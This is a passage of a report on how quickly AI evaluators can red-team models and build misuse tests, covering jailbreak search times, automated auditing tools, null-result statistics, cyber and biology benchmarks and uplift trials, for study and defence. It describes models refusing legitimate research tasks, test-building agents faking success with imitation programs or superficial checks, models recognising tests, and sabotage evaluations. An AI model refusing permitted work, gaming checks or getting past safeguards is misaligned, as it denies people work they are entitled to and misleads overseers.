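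Evaluators should also decide early whom the red team will imitate, because a team imitating a novice with a weekend to spare will get different results from one imitating a state laboratory. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that evaluators often leave this vague, and proposes specifying six attributes beforehand: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For realistic imitations of novices, the AI Security Institute suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems, which evaluators can collect long before the new model exists.

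Finally, the evaluator and the developer should agree on who receives a finding and how quickly. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement, says that UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025 in a continuing programme not tied to a single launch, with rapid feedback between the two teams. An arrangement like this avoids a new negotiation for every model.

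The agreement should also leave time for retesting. After UK AISI reported a weakness in GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but according to The Decoder, UK AISI could not verify how well the final safeguards worked.

Old findings are the easiest part of a red team's work to reuse. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can repeat such a test on every version of a model, but it only shows how well the model resists attacks that somebody has already thought of, and Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve.

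### Time to the first finding

One measure of a red team's work is time to first finding, the hours of expert effort before the team discovers a serious weakness. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares this time for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's testers needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long.

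| System | Type of request | Expert time to a jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading system, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | AISI |
| Leading system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | AISI |
| Recent models from different developers | – | About 30 minutes to about 5 hours | *State of Jailbreaks* |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Cyber misuse | About 6 hours | The Decoder |

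The third row comes from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's red-teaming. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 matches the New York Times' account of OpenAI's newest system.

All these times are about a working day or less, so even a short access window can be enough to show that safeguards fail. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. If safeguards continue to improve, a week may no longer be enough. Another fortyfold increase would raise the 7 hours to 280, or seven weeks of full-time work for one person.

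The times depend heavily on what the testers ask for. UK AISI often found it much easier to get past safeguards on subjects other than biology, even with the same model. A more capable model isn't reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). A red team therefore has to test each new model separately for each kind of harm, because a good result in biology may not carry over to cyber.

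A single search time is also a rough measure. Suppose a team finds weaknesses at a constant average rate of one every 7 hours. One search in ten would succeed within 45 minutes, and one in ten would take more than 16 hours. The difference between 6 and 7 hours in the table is therefore meaningless. Only about one search in forty would succeed within 10 minutes, though, so the improvement between the first two systems is probably real. The searches were also done by experts, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

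### Letting models do the probing

Automated red-teaming gives much of this work to models. One model writes a probe, the target model answers, and the first model uses the answer to choose its next probe. Another model grades the conversation. People read the transcripts with the most worrying grades and adjust the instructions for the next round. This process can adapt to at least small surprises in the target's answers, and an evaluator can run hundreds of conversations at once.

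Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool of this kind, built on Inspect. It tests mainly for the model's own bad behaviour, such as deception, but also for cooperation with harmful requests. The input is a "seed instruction", a short description in ordinary language of a situation and what to look for. The probing model, called the auditor, fills in the details, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the model being tested tries to use. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 scales.

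For Petri's first published results, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. It used five models as auditors, which produced 555 transcripts for each target. Petri runs in minutes. In Anthropic's one direct example of the time it saves, researchers took about 15 minutes to recreate a test that had originally taken more than an afternoon to build. They had already worked out the design, though, so a new idea would probably take longer.

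*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for measuring how often a known behaviour occurs. The researcher supplies a description of the behaviour and, optionally, example transcripts. Bloom's models work out what the behaviour involves, write scenarios that might elicit it, run them and grade the results. The researcher's most hands-on step is checking a few samples before the full run. The team designed and generated test suites for four behaviours in a few days, then ran them on 16 models.

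Both tools depend on the judge model. For Petri, Anthropic compared several judge models with one another. When the same judge scored transcripts twice, its two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 seemed to score OpenAI's models leniently, and o4-mini consistently underrated worrying transcripts. Anthropic advises users to check a sample by hand.

Gupta and colleagues compared Bloom's graders with people by scoring 40 transcripts by hand. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with their scores, and the next best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had 0.75. With so few transcripts, the true figure for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had also refined the judges' instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, so other judges might do better with similar attention. Some of the large disagreements involved highly technical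 transcripts. Many transcripts in misuse tests are technical, so the judges may be less reliable there.

They also tested whether Bloom could detect behaviour that they knew was there. They instructed models to show ten quirks, such as flattery, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom separated the two for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. But the result depended on which model did the probing. For one quirk, becoming increasingly cheerful during a conversation, the difference was only about 1 point on a 10-point scale when GPT-5 did the probing, compared with about 6 points when other models did.

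Petri's auditors are poor at inventing realistic situations, so people still have to supply the ideas. They also struggle to simulate complicated software, and some gave up too easily in early versions or asked leading questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost track of its role in about a tenth of transcripts and acted as the target.

Anthropic has revised the tool twice. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181, and made the conversations more realistic so that fewer models would recognise that they were being tested. As a side effect, the changes made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. Some models seem to have missed these opportunities, which made those models look better behaved.

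Anthropic built Bloom into Petri 3.0 and offered an add-on that tests a model with the system prompt and scaffold it would have in real use. It also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that the results would be independent of any AI developer. Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic donates Petri alignment audits to independent Meridian Labs* (2026) dates the announcement of the handover to 7 May. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

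### People against machines

The published figures for automated red-teaming mostly measure effort. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That would take about 80 years on one chip, or three days on 10,000. Human experts and outside testers also tested the model. OpenAI planned to continue the automated search after release, when an outside team's access would often have ended.

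No one seems to have published a direct comparison between human and automated teams on a 2026 model. A fair comparison would give both teams the same model, requests and number of days, then have specialists count the findings that mattered without knowing which team produced them. Without one, we can't judge which method is better by comparing 700,000 GPU hours with six hours of expert work.

Some evidence suggests that automation can do more than repeat simple probes. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, though people had to invent the technique first. UK AISI's red team also uses automated prompting in its exercises, so "human" times such as the six hours for GPT-5.5 may include some automated help.

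The most likely division of labour is that machines try many variations of known ideas while people look for new ones. This would save the most time on a model that resembles its predecessor. If the model can do something new, people have to notice it before machines can test for it.

### What an empty result means

Sometimes a red team finds nothing. If it made *n* independent attempts and none succeeded, the highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence is

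highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 30 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 failed attempts in a row. After one failed attempt the limit is 95 per cent, so that attempt rules out almost nothing, yet the AI Security Institute's red-teamers usually try each scenario only once.

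An attacker may also make more attempts than the testers did. If 1 per cent of attempts succeed, testers who make 30 will find nothing about three times in four, but an attacker who makes 500 will almost certainly succeed.

Attempts by one team are not independent either, because colleagues tend to share training, tools and ideas. Suppose three people each try ten variations of their own idea, and each person's variations all succeed or fail together. The team has made 30 attempts but tested only three ideas, and the highest plausible rate rises from 10 to 63 per cent. Automation can make this worse, because a single auditor model can produce 300 attempts in an evening, all with the same blind spots. The evaluator would learn more by adding a different auditor or, better, a second human team.

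The same reasoning applies to time. If a team finds nothing in 40 hours of searching, and findings come at a constant rate, the average time to a finding could still be as short as 13 hours.

A red-teaming attempt also counts only if the model had a real chance to fail. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no cases. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in the research. A model that refuses the work has no opportunity to sabotage it, so those runs provide little evidence of what it would do if it accepted.

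When a red team finds nothing, the result is more informative if evaluators have also tested the team on a model with a planted weakness, as Gupta and colleagues did with their quirks. If the team usually finds the planted weakness within a day, then finding nothing in three days with the new model is some evidence that it has no similar weakness. Evaluators can run this test before the new model arrives. However, a planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one.

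Even so, a test that finds nothing can't establish that a model is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, making this point to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026. That month, Anthropic said that despite extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

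### Who decides whether an answer is dangerous?

A positive result needs interpretation too. If a model answers a forbidden question, its safeguards have failed, but the answer may be wrong, or useless to a beginner. UK AISI warns that its jailbreak results don't measure whether answers are correct or useful. Someone who knows the subject has to read the answer to judge that.

Automated graders can help when specialists have written a good rubric and the answer resembles what those specialists expected, but they are weakest on unfamiliar answers. Gupta and colleagues consider Bloom less suitable for tests where the grader must check whether an answer is objectively correct, such as whether code works. The same problem would arise with a laboratory protocol. A grader might rate a confident, detailed but wrong protocol as dangerous, and overlook a short correction that solves a specialist's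 real problem.

The grader can still save specialists a lot of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated run produces 2,000 transcripts, ten of them dangerous. If the grader catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, specialists have to read about 110 transcripts. At half an hour each, that takes about 55 hours, instead of 1,000 hours to read them all. Two specialists could finish in three or four long days, but that would use most of a one-week access window, and they would not see the dangerous transcript the grader missed.

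Running the loop ten times as often would give those two specialists ten times as much to read. An evaluator with a fixed number of experts should therefore work out how many transcripts they can read before setting the size of the run. As with screening tests, the experts should spend some of their time checking what the grader passed.

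## How fast can a test be built for a new misuse capability?

When a red-teamer gets a surprising answer from a model, it is a warning sign, but evaluators still need to know how often the model can produce such an answer, whether older models could too, and whether it would help an attacker. To find out, they need tasks they can repeat and score. For some kinds of cyberattack, software can now build a task in under an hour. In biology and chemistry, specialists still write and check most tasks, and a good new test probably takes months to build.

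### From a warning sign to a working test

| Step | What software can do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the capability | Scan usage records, flag odd scores | Seeing that an odd result matters |
| Write a risk model | Collect published cases | Specialists, holders of secret information |
| Find the step AI might make easier | Little | People who have done the work |
| Choose a safe stand-in | Simulate some tasks | Judging that it is harmless and hard for the right reasons |
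| Write and check tasks | Nearly everything for published software flaws, drafts elsewhere | Expert review |
| Set baselines | Run older models | Recruiting and timing human participants |
| Decide which score matters | Calculate margins of error | Judging what level is dangerous |

Evaluators may first notice a capability through an incident, a developer's monitoring of how people use its models, or open-ended probing. The AI Security Institute also lists changes that could justify testing a released model again, such as a new tool, extra training in one field or an agent framework built by someone else. Routine tests sometimes reveal more than their designers intended. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could trigger known flaws in web browsers and the Linux operating system. The work also uncovered two previously unreported flaws, one of which earned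 a $20,000 bounty from Google.

Writing the risk model and finding the step that AI might make easier depend most on scarce specialists and on people who hold secret information. If the evaluator already has a risk model for the field, the specialists may only have to add a step to it.

In *ABC-Bench*, a biology test for AI agents, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recommend basing risk models on past bioterrorism attempts and on what new technology makes possible. Their three tasks match steps on one possible route to a dangerous DNA sequence. In one task, an agent designs DNA fragments that a laboratory could join together. In another, it tries to get fragments past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In the third, it programs a laboratory robot to join fragments. Building tasks along a route lets evaluators see which steps a model can already do, though these three don't cover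 the whole route.

The stand-in has to be harmless but difficult for the same reason as the real task, and evaluators need evidence that it is. Liu and colleagues checked their robot task in a laboratory, using ordinary research materials. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the robot's instructions, and all three attempts joined the DNA correctly. The model had done worse in the simulator, perhaps because it didn't always check its work there. In the laboratory, a person passed error messages back to it until the program ran. An evaluator who used only the simulator would have underestimated the model.

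An existing pipeline can run the new tasks on older models within hours to get baselines, but human baselines take longer. For *ABC-Bench*, biologists with programming experience spent 175 hours on the three tasks, with a limit of five hours per task. Their fees were $200 per finished task, or roughly $7,000 in total. The researchers also had to check the biologists' qualifications and make sure they didn't use AI.

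Thirty people working at once could complete 175 hours of tasks in a day or two, but finding 30 qualified people at short notice is harder. The resulting baseline was also rough. Only nine to 13 submissions counted for each task, and the average score on the robot task was 20 per cent, give or take 9 points.

### Tests that specialists write

The Virology Capabilities Test gives an idea of how many specialists a broad biology test needs. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the work, says 57 virologists helped develop 322 multiple-choice questions. Many of the questions came from practical problems the virologists had met in their own experiments, and the answers were meant to be hard to find online.

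The team then gave each expert questions from their own specialities, leaving out any that the expert had written or reviewed. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than 53 per cent of the experts, and its o3 model scored in the 95th percentile. All the models tested were already widely available, so the test came too late to inform the decision to release them. The delay also put developers behind on safeguards, which AI Frontiers estimates can take months more because a developer has to decide what a model should refuse, collect examples, train the model and test its filters.

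AI Frontiers doesn't say how long the test took to build or what it cost. If each question took five hours to write, review and correct, the test would have taken about 1,600 hours of work, or 28 hours for each of the 57 virologists. They could do this in a week if they were all free at once, so most of the calendar time would probably go on recruiting them and waiting for reviews.

The test also shows why evaluators shouldn't guess which score is dangerous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a more recent model, uses only the questions without images and reports that experts scored 21.1 per cent on them. If a developer chose 50 per cent as the level of concern because it sounds like a modest pass mark, the threshold would be more than twice the experts' score. AI Frontiers complains that some companies' thresholds are becoming so high that a real virologist might not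 reach them.

DualChem is a chemistry test with 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, developed the test with CAISSI, the US government's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the two announced their partnership in February 2025. Scale published the test 20 months later, in October 2026.

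Those 20 months also include choosing chemistry as the subject, which the government did, and Scale's testing of about 30 models, so they don't show how long the test took to build. Neither partner has said when the writing started or how many people worked on it. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the company could easily build similar tests for other fields. Scale has a commercial interest in saying so, but a second test could reuse the agreement and the review process.

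Models typically answered about half of DualChem's questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent, so the test still had room to measure progress when it came out. The models also answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. But these scores don't measure how much a novice would gain from a model's help, which requires an uplift trial.

A cyber test may need serious, unpublished vulnerabilities, which can be scarce. EquiStamp's Chris Canal quoted $50,000 to $100,000 for one, so a test with 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone had built a task. The test could also lose its value quickly, because each flaw becomes public knowledge once the software's maker fixes it. Axios reports that one AI company told Canal its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but the model would be searching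 for weaknesses in other people's systems.

### Tests that software builds

Tens of thousands of new software flaws are published each year, and test builders can use them for free. Each gets an entry in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), but the entry is usually only a short description with some links. To turn an entry into a test task, someone has to find the vulnerable version of the program, get it running, write an attack that triggers the flaw and write a check that detects success. One team of 43 people spent over 3,600 hours doing this for 368 flaws in Linux, or about ten hours per flaw.

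Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, used a group of AI agents called CVE-GENIE to reproduce published software flaws. The first agents collect and summarise the source code, security notices and patch. Others rebuild the vulnerable program and write the attack. The last ones write a checker that releases a secret string only if the attack has worked. "Critic" agents review the others' work along the way. CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 recent flaws, or 51 per cent, at an average of $2.77 per flaw. A model working alone, even o3, could not reproduce one.

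The agents made some mistakes. When they couldn't install a program, they sometimes built a simplified imitation and attacked that instead. They also installed the latest version of a program, which no longer had the flaw. One early checker only looked for the name of an error in the program's output, which a fake attack could have printed. The critics caught many of these problems, but an agent that had built an imitation often hadn't fixed it after five rounds of criticism.

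A successor described in *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes an average of 48 minutes per flaw, compared with 5 to 24 hours for an expert. Its tasks require a model to repair a flaw, but evaluators could probably adapt the same set-ups to test attacks. Luo and colleagues first used the software to rebuild 215 tasks that experts had made by hand, and about 95 per cent of its repairs passed the experts' tests. They report that 20 copies running at once rebuilt the whole set in under five hours. At 48 minutes each, this should have taken nearly nine hours, so the two figures may measure different things.

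The software did less well on flaws that no expert had prepared. It tried 554 of them and marked 499 as successful. People checked those 499 and rejected 187, more than a third. Some of the rejected tasks used imitation programs, some searched the code for suspicious text instead of running an attack, and others accidentally revealed the repair. That left 312 sound tasks, or 56 per cent of all attempts. Luo and colleagues report a success rate of 66.2 per cent, but this excludes flaws that could not be reproduced and, judging by the arithmetic, 41 failures caused by faulty scripts or outside interruptions.

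Checking a test can therefore take longer than building it. At 48 minutes per attempt, 20 copies of the software could work through 554 flaws in about 22 hours. If a person needed half an hour to check each of the 499 claimed successes, the checking would take 250 hours, or about six weeks full-time.

Software may soon do much of the checking too. Luo and colleagues' first AI judge too readily accepted the building agents' excuses, and wrongly approved 16 of 70 cases. After they gave it a detailed list of faults and told it to ignore the excuses, it agreed with human reviewers on all 500 cases. This result would be more convincing if the judge did as well on kinds of fault that weren't on the list.

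*SEC-bench Pro* uses stricter checks from the start. It includes a task only if an attack works on the vulnerable version of a program and fails on the repaired one. The test has 344 tasks from browsers and Linux, and the best agent solved 58 per cent. OpenAI has since used it on GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6.

These systems work best on flaws that are easy to reproduce. Luo and colleagues favoured flaws with a published attack, and marked down those in Windows, household devices and other products that are hard to run on an ordinary Linux server. An evaluator worried about attacks on industrial equipment would get much less help. The systems also build more tests of a kind that already exists, so people would have to design the first test for a new kind of capability, such as deceiving a company's staff over several weeks.

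### Why biology is slower

A computer can run an attack on a program hundreds of times and detect immediately whether it worked. The repaired version of the program serves as a control, because the same attack should fail on it. A laboratory protocol may take days or weeks to try, and it can fail because of a bad reagent or a technician's mistake. Biology also has no public catalogue of thousands of dangerous procedures with known results, and creating one would be reckless.

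Tests can be scored automatically when the biological work is done on a computer. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026) tests whether agents can analyse pathogen genomes, and software marks each completed run as correct or incorrect. *ABC-Bench* scores designs and robot programs similarly. These tests are useful, but a novice who fails at growing cells needs help that they don't measure.

Another approach is to start with a correct laboratory protocol, have software insert an error, and ask a model to repair it, so that a correct answer is known in advance. *LabCompiler* (2026) uses this method, but it still needed five reviewers with doctorates and several years of laboratory experience to check a fifth of the test cases of each type. Experts prepared another 259 cases from real protocols one at a time. Because an error may have more than one good repair, the grader has to understand the answer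 rather than just compare it with a reference answer.

Grading a test may become easier to automate before writing one does. According to *SciHazard* (2026), the usual AI graders lack the expertise for difficult science and tend to judge answers by superficial features. The paper's own grader looks up relevant material first, and it agreed with experts more closely than the alternatives. Experts still had to mark answers for that comparison, and they would need to do so again for a new kind of danger.

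### How tests wear out

Evaluators have to keep working on a test after they have built it, because improving models saturate it. WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that could be misused, is saturated for strong models. AI Frontiers put OpenAI's o1 at around 87 per cent in 2025, against 60 per cent for human experts. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), three other models scored between 83 and 86 per cent, with margins of error of about 2 points. The report's own model scored 78 per cent, so the test can still show that a model is weaker than its rivals, but it no longer helps much in judging which of the strongest models is most dangerous.

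Newer tests are also becoming less useful. By the time Liu and colleagues published *ABC-Bench* in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on fragment design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores on the robot task. The supplier-checks task was harder, but both Claude models and GPT-5.4 refused it every time, even though the researchers had worded it to hide its purpose. Without refusal-free versions of those models, an evaluator would learn almost nothing about their ability from that task.

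In cyber, *CWE-bench* (2026) tests how well agents find and repair flaws. The leading agents solved 79 per cent of its 250 tasks when they had four tries at each, and three agents together solved 90 per cent (226 tasks). UK AISI needed harder cyber ranges once models began to finish "The Last Ones". Cisco told Axios that it had built its own test because no existing one could measure its new security models properly.

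The work needed to keep tests current depends on how long each one lasts. If a team needs six months to build a biology test that stays useful for a year, it will spend half its time replacing that test. An evaluator with four such tests in different fields needs two full-time teams to replace them. If models improve faster and each test lasts only six months, it needs four teams.

Once a model does better than experts at solving laboratory problems, replacing those problems with harder ones may test knowledge that an attacker doesn't need. Evaluators may have to return to the risk model to find the next step that still holds attackers up, and there may not always be a good one to test. Zhang quotes a February 2026 warning from Anthropic that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold may soon be difficult or impossible with current methods.

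A test can also become less useful because its answers get into a model's training data, which evaluators call contamination. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. Tests that use published software flaws carry this risk, which is one reason someone might pay $50,000 for an unpublished flaw. Luo and colleagues compared models' scores on flaws published before and after each model's release, and nearly all the models did worse on the later ones.

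They think the models probably knew the older programs better, and so found the right part of the code sooner, rather than simply having memorised the repairs. Either way, a test made of old flaws would overestimate how well a model attacks or defends unfamiliar software. Luo and colleagues therefore keep adding new flaws to their public test, LiveCVEBench, which began with 190 tasks. Such updates are practical in cyber because building the test is mostly automated.

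In biology and chemistry, evaluators rely more on secrecy. Scale keeps DualChem's data private, and participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had to agree not to share the questions. Secrecy protects a test from contamination and keeps dangerous material out of circulation, but fewer outsiders can then spot mistakes.

### A warning from coding tests

Outsiders have had many chances to check SWE-bench, a family of tests in which models fix real software problems. OpenAI tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework. In August 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had reviewed to remove faults in the original. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that the test was increasingly contaminated. OpenAI had also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model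 often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. These were the most suspect tasks, so the share in the whole test was probably lower.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro (unrelated to *SEC-bench Pro*), but later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of its tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some tasks were too vague or misleading, and others so strict that they skewed the results. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

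Faults like these could lead to a wrong decision about safeguards. If 30 per cent of a test's tasks rejected every correct answer, a perfect model would score 70 per cent, and a developer whose threshold for adding safeguards was 75 per cent would never add them. Leaked answers would instead make a weak model look dangerous.

Evaluators who build a test quickly are especially at risk of making its checks too strict, because the easiest check to write expects a single known answer. *CWE-bench* warns that such checks reject good repairs that differ from the expected one. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with attacks, since a strong model may reach a known flaw by a route that the original repair didn't cover. They had a language model judge the evidence instead. The judge was right 99.1 per cent of the time when it accepted an attack, and it accepted 97.2 per cent of the valid attacks.

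SWE-bench's faults survived human review and years of public use, so a test that specialists write in a fortnight will almost certainly have some too. Evaluators can still use a rough test if they treat its results as provisional. They might begin with 20 tasks, test several older models on them and have a specialist attempt each one. They could then read the new model's failures to see whether the model or the task was at fault. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error is about 11 percentage points for a model that succeeds half the time, so a score just below the threshold would not be reassuring. While specialists write and check the remaining tasks, the developer can limit access to the model or strengthen its safeguards.

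## Which measurements cannot be hurried?

More staff and faster software can shorten many of the delays described so far, but they help much less when a test has to wait for a novice to learn, for cells to grow or for a skilled person to finish a week-long task. Uplift trials and tests made up of very long tasks both have this problem.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet only. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks modelled on the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Participants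 received safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory skills or told them which reagents to use. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with the safety filters switched off.

The researchers had decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

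Other results favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and those who succeeded did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled the trial's five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial makes a very large effect unlikely but can't distinguish a moderate benefit from none.

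The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared. A researcher who helped run the trial wrote for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants could use two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only for the last part of the trial. By the time Hong and colleagues published their paper on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had released three successors to the Opus 4 model that participants started with, and OpenAI had moved from o3 to GPT-5.3-Codex. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models since.

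### Why the groups have to be large

Few novices finish difficult laboratory work, with or without AI, and rare successes are hard to compare. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent if AI makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance, known as its power, of detecting a real difference of the assumed size.

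| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 5% | 15% | 138 |
| 5% | 25% | 47 |
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 67 |
| 55.3% | 68.8% | 199 |

A trial needs 276 people in total to detect a rise in the success rate from 5 to 15 per cent. If AI only doubles the rate to 10 per cent, the trial needs more than 860 people. A doubling could still matter a great deal if many people were trying to build a weapon.

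The fourth row shows the success rates that Hong and colleagues had expected. They aimed for 90 per cent power with a one-sided test, which required about 75 people per group. Given the success rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The last row uses the cell-culture results. Reliably detecting a true difference as large as the one observed there would take nearly 200 people per group, so it isn't surprising that the result fell just short of statistical significance.

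Expert opinion was a poor substitute for the trial. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). The forecasts, as reported by Hong and colleagues, were 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it, and both were far too high.

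A shorter trial could be even less informative. With four weeks instead of eight, fewer people would finish the core tasks, so the evaluator would need larger groups to detect the same relative improvement. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need to be longer, to give novices enough time. Counting completed steps instead of finished workflows would provide more data from the same people, but an attacker must complete every step to produce a virus.

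### What can be ready before the first session

Setting up the first trial took much longer than the laboratory work. It occupied four people for more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit the participants. A second trial could reuse most of the protocol, the safety training, the software that blocks AI tools for the control group and the code for analysing results. The team could also keep a list of volunteers and ask the ethics board to approve a trial that doesn't name the models in advance.

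The control group is harder to reuse. A new trial could give AI to every participant and compare them with the 76 people who had only the internet in 2025, which would halve the number of people it needs to recruit. But if the new volunteers were more skilled, or the laboratory better organised, their better results would look like uplift from the AI. Testing several models at once against one new control group is safer. With 138 people per group, testing three models this way takes 552 people, while three separate trials would take 828.

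Bench space also has to be ready. Hong and colleagues divided their participants between morning and afternoon sessions. A trial with 276 people would need nearly twice as much space, or a second round lasting another eight weeks.

The final paper appeared almost six months after the last session, a wait more than three times as long as the eight weeks of laboratory work. A prepared team could probably give a developer or government the main results within a few weeks and publish the full analysis later. But preparation wouldn't shorten the laboratory work, which belongs to the fixed part of the speed-up formula in the first section. Even with instant analysis, the trial would take longer than the seven weeks for which a leading model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index.

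Money may be easier to find than staff. METR's author thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such trials well, and notes that building LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, cost an estimated $2.9 million. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million in government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. A permanent trial team would suit that aim and use a small part of the budget.

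### Trials without a laboratory

Trials can be much faster if participants do all the work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 novices attempted eight sets of biology tasks and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four task sets that had an expert score.

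Of these people, 47 typically did one task each and could have finished within two working days if they had all started together. The other ten answered many written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The researchers needed fewer people because they could compare each person's work with and without AI, but the work took longer. An evaluator with a large pool of volunteers could therefore run a computer-only trial in days, but the laboratory trial could not be done that quickly with any number of volunteers.

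Developers have already used small trials of this kind before a release. The same paper says that trials on planning to acquire a biological weapon contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The paper criticises earlier trials for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. If a trial with five people in each group recorded only success or failure, three successes in one group and none in the other would not be a statistically significant difference. Scoring each plan on a scale provides more information from a small group, but chance can still greatly affect the result.

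Faster assessments answer a narrower question. The two trials used models of about the same age, but the computer trial found a fourfold gain while the laboratory trial found no clear gain in completing the core tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The trials also differed in their tasks and participants, so comparing their results doesn't measure this gap exactly. Still, an evaluator who ran only the computer trial could badly overestimate how much a novice would achieve in a laboratory.

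### Tasks that take a person days

Long tasks cause a different kind of delay. To find a model's time horizon, METR gives it tasks of many lengths and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from how long a task takes a skilled person. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 per cent, so METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that.

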